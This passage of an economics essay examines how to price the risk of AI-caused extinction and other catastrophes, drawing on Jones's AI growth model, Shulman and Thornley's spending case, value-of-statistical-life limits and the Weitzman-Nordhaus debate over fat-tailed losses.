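In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers whether to use an AI that would raise consumption by 10% a year but have a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. Each year of use therefore has an expected cost of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% and they should never start.

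Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Jones also asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for infinite consumption, and how the answer changes if AI also halves the ordinary death rate.

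| *γ* | Best period of use | Gain in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Acceptable one-off risk for infinite consumption | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 3% | 27% |

If *γ* is above 1, utility from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little to the utility of someone already comfortable. The value of a longer life has no such limit in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and many people would accept a considerable risk of early death in exchange.

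The last column depends on treating extinction as a large number of individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is 10% in both cases. He notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view would justify more caution. If 10% of the population died, the survivors could rebuild.

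His first model also assumes that growth stops when people switch the AI off. An online post with a similar title, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which in one case shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15.

### A cheaper case for spending

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* also argues for more spending without counting future generations, but it considers a much smaller programme. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, they put the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, which combine to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within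 ten years.

They assume that a set of precautions would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and calculate the benefit to the United States as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
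4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

They expect the precautions to cost less than $400 billion. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a benefit worth $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test that counts only them.

Most of these inputs are deliberately unfavourable to the programme. With values that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the risk reduction is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that resemble ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, the benefit at their cautious values would be $323 billion, less than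 the programme's cost.

Their budget also allocates little to AI, which accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimates. About 94% of the itemised costs are for defence against biological threats, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, or 3%. On its own, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, about one part in 700 of the AI risk for the decade. That is a very small reduction, but no one can measure whether a research grant achieves it.

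### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Governments spend much less on extinction risks than these calculations would justify. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, uses asteroids as a test. In 2022, NASA showed that it could deflect an asteroid by changing the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that could end civilisation at 1 in 700,000, and of one that could destroy a city at 1 in 20,000. She gives an impact of the second kind a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together, these estimates give a yearly risk to the country of about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk.

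Over ten years, the reduction is 12 in a million, or about 4,000 lives among 340 million Americans. The work cost roughly $3 billion, so the implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give. The calculation is rough, as Chevalier says. It counts a strike on one American city as though it killed the whole population. Counting only the larger impacts raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

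Posner made a similar calculation two decades earlier and also found too little spending. The US asteroid budget was then about $3.9 million a year, which on his estimate of the loss made sense only if the yearly chance of a strike that killed 1.5 billion people was 1 in 769 million. Astronomers put the chance at between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 100 million, which would justify $30 million to $60 million a year. The United States now spends around $300 million a year, well above Posner's benchmark but below Chevalier's. Her benchmark is higher mainly because the probability she uses is at least 70 times his.

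Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. The second seems more plausible for asteroids, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence.

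She also points out that preventing extinction protects every country, including those that paid nothing. In the pandemic, by contrast, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would ignore 96% of the lives it saved. Also, if one country slows AI development for safety, others may speed up to gain an economic advantage.

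### The VSL at the scale of extinction

The VSL formula from the first section shows where these calculations begin to fail:

VSL = [*u(w)* − *v(w)*] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*u′(w)* + *p* *v′(w)*]

As before, *w* is wealth or lifetime consumption, *p* is the probability of death, and *u* and *v* are a person's utility if alive and if dead. The terms *u′(w)* and *v′(w)* are the extra utility from one more dollar in each case.

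An extra dollar is usually worth more to people who live to spend it than to people who don't, so *u′(w)* is larger than *v′(w)*. As *p* rises, the denominator gives more weight to *v′(w)* and shrinks, which raises the VSL. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. People who will probably die soon have little reason to save their money, so they will pay more for any improvement in their chances. If money has no value to the dead, the VSL is twice as high at a 50% risk as at a risk close to zero, but only 1% higher at a 1% risk, so the effect hardly matters for Jones's baseline.

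Extinction also changes *v(w)*. Part of the loss from an ordinary death is offset because children or others inherit the money. If everybody dies, there are no heirs, so the same person should pay somewhat more to avoid a risk of extinction than an equal risk of dying alone. Wage studies can't measure this difference because workers who die on the job leave survivors.

The limit on what people can afford is a bigger problem. Martin and Pindyck report an average VSL of seven times lifetime consumption. Multiplying that by a 1-in-7 risk of death gives a price equal to a person's entire lifetime consumption. Their model can also show what someone would actually pay, because it accounts for each extra sacrifice hurting more than the last. The table assumes that *γ* is 3.

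| Risk removed | VSL × risk, as a share of lifetime consumption | What the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 35% | 23% |
| 10% | 70% | 35% |
| 1 in 7 | 100% | 42% |
| 100% | 700% | 74% |

Multiplying the VSL by the risk of death is accurate for small risks, but the result is about a tenth too high at a 1% risk and double what it should be at 10%. Martin and Pindyck expect people to pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but nobody can pay more than they have, which in this example is only a seventh of the VSL.

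The totals for whole countries are just as unrealistic. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, or about 113 years of US GDP. No one could pay or receive that much. The figure is only the rate at which people trade small amounts of money for small amounts of safety, multiplied far beyond any observed trade.

### Poorer countries and people not yet born

Most of the people extinction would kill live outside the rich countries, in places with lower estimates of the VSL. Chevalier puts European values at about half the American ones. The total for the world's 8.2 billion people is $82,000 trillion at an American value of $10 million each, and about $20,500 trillion at the world average of $2.5 million used in the pandemic calculation, which assumed that the value of a life rises in proportion to income. Posner's total was $600 trillion. A precaution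 that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $82 billion at the American value, $20.5 billion at the world average and $0.6 billion using Posner's total.

How much the VSL rises with income is uncertain. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that it rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% when income rises by 1%. On that basis, people in a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of about $3 million, compared with $1 million if the VSL were proportional to income.

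People with different incomes would also accept different risks. In Jones's growth model with *γ* at 2, the average American should accept AI that raises consumption by 10% a year if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone with half as much to spend and 0.8% for someone with twice as much, but they would all face the same risk, whoever made the decision. The model fails for the poorest people because it gives a year of life a negative value when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many millions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living.

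Economists can't observe the VSL of people not yet born, because those people make no choices about risky jobs or safety products. In one case, Jones includes a single future generation the size of the present population, which raises his baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But the number of future people is a guess, and philosophers disagree about whether to count them. Leigh takes the main division from Derek Parfit. On a person-affecting view, extinction harms only the people who die, because someone who never exists loses nothing. On the total view, the loss also includes the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed.

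Discounting can give future people almost no weight, even on the total view. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Without discounting, future lives could outweigh everything else. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government acting on that basis might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies for survivors, and that voters would soon remove it. They therefore recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

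### Small changes in probability

Defenders of the method can reply that a government only has to value a small reduction in risk, which the VSL measures, and doesn't need the $3,400 trillion total. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 5 in 100,000 a year, about half the extra risk in the earlier example of two jobs. Wage studies cover risks of that size, so the price is no more doubtful than for a road safety rule.

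This answers most of the objections about affordability for decisions about how much to spend on precautions. It doesn't help a government deciding whether to allow a technology with a 5% or 10% chance of killing everybody, because each person's risk then changes by far more than any wage study covers. It also doesn't settle whether a death in an extinction is worse than an ordinary death.

It also leaves the probability as the hardest number to find. A regulator can check a road safety rule against the number of road deaths in the following years. Physicists could use the age of the Moon to limit the estimated risk from one collider, and their limits still differed by a factor of ten million. AI safety research has no comparable record. At a VSL of $10 million, spending $100 billion a year for a decade is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points and wasteful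 if it lowers it by 0.01, but observers probably couldn't tell which had happened.

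## The climate economics dispute over unbounded expected losses

Multiplying a probability by a loss gives a usable price only if losses have a limit or become rare fast enough as they grow. In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change may meet neither condition, because its worst outcomes are so bad and so hard to rule out that they dominate the average. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, and Robert Pindyck, who co-wrote the pandemic model, disagreed. The same question arises for AI, since nobody knows how bad the worst AI disaster could be.

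### How a cap can set the price

Suppose, as an invented example, that one AI disaster happens every year, that it always costs at least $1 billion, and that the chance of the cost exceeding an amount *x* is

P(loss above *x*) = ($1 billion ÷ *x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* determines how quickly large losses become rare. If *a* is 1, one disaster in 100 costs more than $100 billion, and if *a* is 0.7, one in 25 does. To calculate the expected loss, we also choose a cap, the largest loss we count. If the cap is *M* billion dollars, the expected loss in billions is 1 + (*M*^(1 − *a*) − 1) ÷ (1 − *a*), or 1 + ln *M* when *a* is exactly 1.

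| Cap on the loss | Expected loss, *a* = 0.7 | Expected loss, *a* = 1 | Expected loss, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $10 trillion | $50.5 billion | $10.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $1 quadrillion | $208 billion | $14.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | $3.0 billion |

The cap hardly affects the expected loss when *a* is 1.5, but when *a* is 0.7, the expected loss roughly doubles each time the cap rises tenfold, without limit. In the second case the distribution has a fat tail, meaning extreme losses stay likely enough to dominate the average. Weitzman uses "fat tail" more broadly, for any distribution in which the probability of extremes falls more slowly than exponentially.

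Insurers could still report a probable maximum loss for a risk whose average loss is infinite. The 1-in-250-year loss is $2.7 trillion when *a* is 0.7 and $250 billion when *a* is 1.

### The dismal theorem

The fat tail in the example is an assumption. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how one can arise simply because people have to estimate a risk from limited evidence, a result he called the dismal theorem.

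Weitzman asks how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future. His model has two dates, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, and utility follows the formula in Martin and Pindyck's pandemic model. If *η*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and each extra dollar becomes enormously valuable.

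Suppose first that they know how uncertain the future is, and that the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known standard deviation *s*. Extreme outcomes are then rare enough that the answer is finite. With *η* at 2, the uncertainty multiplies it by exp(2*s*²), which is 7.4 if *s* is 1 and about 66 million if *s* is 3.

In practice, people have to infer *s* from limited observations. The evidence may suggest that *s* is about 1, but it can't exclude 3 or 5. The probability they give to a large *s* falls only as a power of *s*, while the multiplier grows exponentially. A 1-in-a-million chance that *s* is 3 adds 66 to the average, and a 1-in-a-trillion chance that it is 5 adds about 5 billion. The average over every possible value of *s* is infinite.

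Not knowing *s* also changes the forecast from a normal distribution to a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. With ten observations, the chance of an outcome at least six standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in a billion if *s* were known. More observations narrow the gap, but no finite number closes it.

In this setting, the most that people would pay to remove the uncertainty approaches 100% of their consumption. Weitzman takes this as a warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may leave out the most important part of the distribution, not as a recommendation to spend that much.

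### Two forecasts from the same evidence

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives a more concrete example using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He fits two distributions to the same pair of estimates, a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C.

| Eventual warming | Fat-tailed distribution | Thin-tailed distribution |
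|---|---|---|
| At least 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| At least 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| At least 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

The two forecasts agree on everything the evidence covers, but they differ by a factor of 20,000 on warming of at least 10 °C.

A fat tail for temperature makes the expected loss large only if the damage at high temperatures is also severe. Weitzman notes that the damage formula in Nordhaus's model, extended to 10 °C, gives a loss of only 19% of world output. After two centuries of 2% growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Nordhaus never meant the formula to cover such temperatures, and Weitzman prefers one that uses an exponential. With the same coefficient, Weitzman's formula gives a loss of 21% at 10 °C. At 20 °C, Nordhaus's formula gives 49% and Weitzman's gives 62%. The two differ greatly only at temperatures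 for which both are guesses.

### A cap based on the value of civilisation

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest possible level of consumption, *D*, below which people die. He derives it from a quantity *λ* that works like the value of a statistical life (VSL), except that the risk is now the end of civilisation, or even of life on Earth. The formula is

*D* = [1 + (*η* − 1)*λ*]^(−1 ÷ (*η* − 1))

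Ordinary VSL estimates suggest that *λ* is around 100 times yearly consumption per person. Weitzman thinks the value for civilisation should be much higher, but wage studies can't be used to estimate how much higher. He calculates that if *λ* is 1,000 and *η* is 2, people would pay 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that would end all life. The next table applies his method to other values of *λ*. The 83% seems to be a share of one year's consumption, because VSL estimates are multiples of a year's consumption. The last column therefore spreads the payment over 40 years, without discounting.

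| *λ* | Lowest consumption, as a share of today's | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk, all in one year | The same, spread over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1.2% a year |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 11% a year |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 56% a year |

Paying in instalments makes the sums less alarming, but they still depend mainly on *λ* and range from about what some countries spend on defence to more than half of all consumption.

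If *λ* is fixed, enough observations make the chance of consumption falling close to *D* negligible, and the cap stops mattering. But however much evidence people have, some larger value of *λ* would make the cap matter again. An analyst who wants to ignore the tail therefore needs a reason other than data to believe that *λ* is not too large.

### Bounded utility and finite wealth

Nordhaus and Pindyck both object to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, people should pay this even if the chance of impact were only 1 in 10²⁰. But societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

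Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that if marginal utility has a limit, the expected value is finite however fat the tail is. A thin tail can then even justify more spending than a fat one. Another of Weitzman's tables shows how this could happen. If greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of at least 5 °C of warming would be 25% with the fat tail and 29% with the thin one, while the chance of at least 10 °C would be 3.2% and 0.1% respectively. If 5 °C were already about as bad as things could get, the thin-tailed forecast would be more worrying.

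Weitzman (2009) had already replied to this kind of objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agrees that economists can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the distribution, but the result is then a large finite number whose size depends on where they put the limit. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem. It means analysts have to defend their choice of limit, as they have to defend a discount rate.

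A limit based on wealth doesn't settle the matter either, because people can lose more than they can pay. In the invented example with *a* at 0.7, capping the loss at one year of world output, about $130 trillion, gives an expected loss of $112 billion. Using Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction as the cap gives $178 billion, and valuing all 8.2 billion lives at the American rate gives $787 billion. All three caps are defensible, and the highest result is seven times the lowest.

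### How fat is the tail?

Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. He argues that Weitzman misread the climate evidence by averaging the upper 5% limits of 22 studies, when independent studies should be pooled into a narrower estimate. Weitzman replies that the studies are different models rather than samples from one, and that even a 2% chance of warming above the averaged limit would disturb him. Nordhaus proposes an upper limit of about 12 °C for climate sensitivity, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation between temperature and carbon dioxide in the ice record overstates the gas's effect and gives an upper limit. Weitzman answers that an upper limit on temperature would not limit the harm.

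Nordhaus then tested the tail of economic disasters directly, using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looking at falls of at least 15% over ten years. If the chance of consumption dropping below a fraction *c* of its old level is proportional to *c*^*b*, a small *b* means a fat tail, and Weitzman's price is infinite when *η* is at least *b*. Nordhaus estimated *b* at 4.2 for the whole sample. Using a round figure of 3, he concluded that *η* would have to be at least 4, more than economists normally observe.

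His evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. He appears to have set the requirement for *η* one unit too high, by applying a formula for probability densities to an exponent he estimated from cumulative probabilities. With *b* at 3, an *η* of 3 is enough, which is the value Martin and Pindyck mostly use. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate of *b* drops to 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so the part of the tail that matters most depends largely on a single country.

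### Policy and learning

Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their infinite expected loss would not affect any decision. He suggests checking whether the best decision keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events. Suppose a building code bans houses within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on the worst earthquake in 100 years. Planners can ignore the tail if the best distance is still about 100 metres for the worst earthquake in 10,000 years, but not if it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres as they include rarer earthquakes.

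The same check works for the invented AI disasters. Suppose that a safety programme costs $20 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster. With *a* at 0.7, it saves $5.5 billion a year if the cap is $100 billion and $104 billion if the cap is $1 quadrillion, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the cap. With *a* at 1, it saves $2.8 billion and $7.4 billion, less than it costs in both cases. The expected loss is infinite without a cap, but the cap would have to exceed $10²⁵, more than any plausible loss, for the programme to be worthwhile.

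Critics including Nordhaus also argue that governments can wait, learn how bad the problem is and correct their course. Weitzman considers this too optimistic for climate change because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. About 70% of any extra amount remains after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after 1,000 years. By the time people knew a disaster was coming, they might be unable to prevent it. A developer can withdraw a faulty AI model much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within three days, so the argument for waiting and learning is stronger for harms that end when the model is withdrawn. Withdrawal would not help against a pathogen that somebody had already made with the model's help.

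Weitzman's last argument is that we should err on the side of caution when experts disagree. If one adviser says that a house needs full fire insurance and an equally credible one says that it doesn't, the owner shouldn't decide by tossing a coin. The invented example supports this argument. If we give a 10% chance to *a* being 0.7 and a 90% chance to it being 1.5, with a cap of $1 quadrillion, the expected loss is $23.5 billion, and nearly 90% of it comes from the forecast we consider unlikely. But the same arithmetic gives great influence to anyone who proposes a fat enough tail, however weak the evidence for it, as long as we give the proposal some probability.

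Other economists have since criticised the standard models more strongly than Weitzman did. According to The Intercept, Joseph Stiglitz, Nicholas Stern and Charlotte Taylor called models like Nordhaus's "inadequate to capture deep uncertainty and extreme risk".

### Several catastrophes at once

Nordhaus warned that anyone who accepted Weitzman's dismal theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", since so many disasters could be infinitely bad. Weitzman replied that only half a dozen or so were serious candidates. Martin and Pindyck proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that even when losses are finite, a society facing several catastrophes can't decide about them one at a time.

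Suppose society faces two independent disasters. Removing either one alone is worth 40% of consumption and costs 30%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. If *η* is 2, removing both is worth 57%, less than the 80% sum of their separate values. Once society has removed one disaster, removing the other is worth only 28.6% of the remaining consumption but still costs 30%. The best policy is therefore to remove only one, even though the two disasters are identical.

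Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, give the general rule. If *w* is the willingness to pay (WTP) to remove a disaster and *τ* is the cost, both as shares of consumption, they convert the two into units of utility:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − *η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1 − *η*) − 1

The best set of disasters to remove is the one with the highest value of (1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s). The rule adds benefits but multiplies costs, because each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful. Martin and Pindyck apply it to seven disasters using their own rough estimates, and treat all seven, including the pandemic, as cuts in consumption. The last two columns follow from their figures.

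| Disaster | Cost | WTP, *η* = 2 | WTP, *η* = 4 | Remove if *η* = 2? | Remove if *η* = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

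Considered alone, each disaster is worth averting, since willingness to pay (WTP) exceeds cost in every row. With *η* at 4, the seven separate WTPs add up to 91% of consumption, yet society would pay only 44% to avert all seven disasters. When the disasters are considered together, averting climate change is not worthwhile with *η* at 2 but is with *η* at 4. Averting storms falls just short at 4, so a slightly lower cost would make it worthwhile.

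These figures are finite only because of assumptions like those Weitzman and Nordhaus disputed. Martin and Pindyck use a power law for the size of each loss. With their exponent for climate change, willingness to pay is below 100% of consumption only if *η* is below 5.

AI is not on their list, but adding it would affect which other disasters are worth averting. Suppose removing the risk of an AI disaster were worth 20% of consumption and cost 3%. With *η* at 2, that risk would be well worth removing, but the risk of bioterrorism no longer would be. Most studies price AI risk alone, so they can't show this effect.

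### Where AI fits

Weitzman and Nordhaus mention AI only in passing in the original dispute, and neither analyses it. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, along with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility.

Weitzman worries less about asteroids and genetically modified crops than about climate change. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a large impact is small and fairly certain. For genetically modified crops, he relies on the general principle that nature has already tried countless mutations, so an artificial plant is unlikely to outcompete the survivors. AI has neither a long record nor an obvious principle of that kind, so by his criteria it probably belongs closer to climate change.

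Jones's models of AI risk avoid an infinite loss because he sets the cost of extinction at a fixed amount based on the VSL. His results therefore depend on that amount much as Weitzman's depend on *λ*.

Loss data can't yet show how fat the tail is for AI. Suppose insurers had records of ten AI disasters that each cost more than $1 billion, and their best estimate of *a* was 1. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7. With a cap of $1 quadrillion, the expected loss per disaster would be about $2 trillion if *a* were 0.5 and $2.4 billion if it were 1.7. To narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 1.1, insurers would need records of about 400 such disasters. Of the six events that Laux and colleagues at CyberCube chose to illustrate their families of AI losses, only one had a stated cost above $1 billion, and that was a copyright settlement.

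Insurers could estimate an exponent from thousands of smaller losses, which are much more common, but they would have to assume that it also holds for losses a million times larger. Nordhaus's data on national output give reason to doubt this, since his estimate of the exponent fell from 4.2 to 2.4 when he looked only at the worst cases. The theorem also assumes that every observation comes from the same unchanging process. Weitzman expects the problem to be worse when the process is changing, and developers replace AI models every few months.
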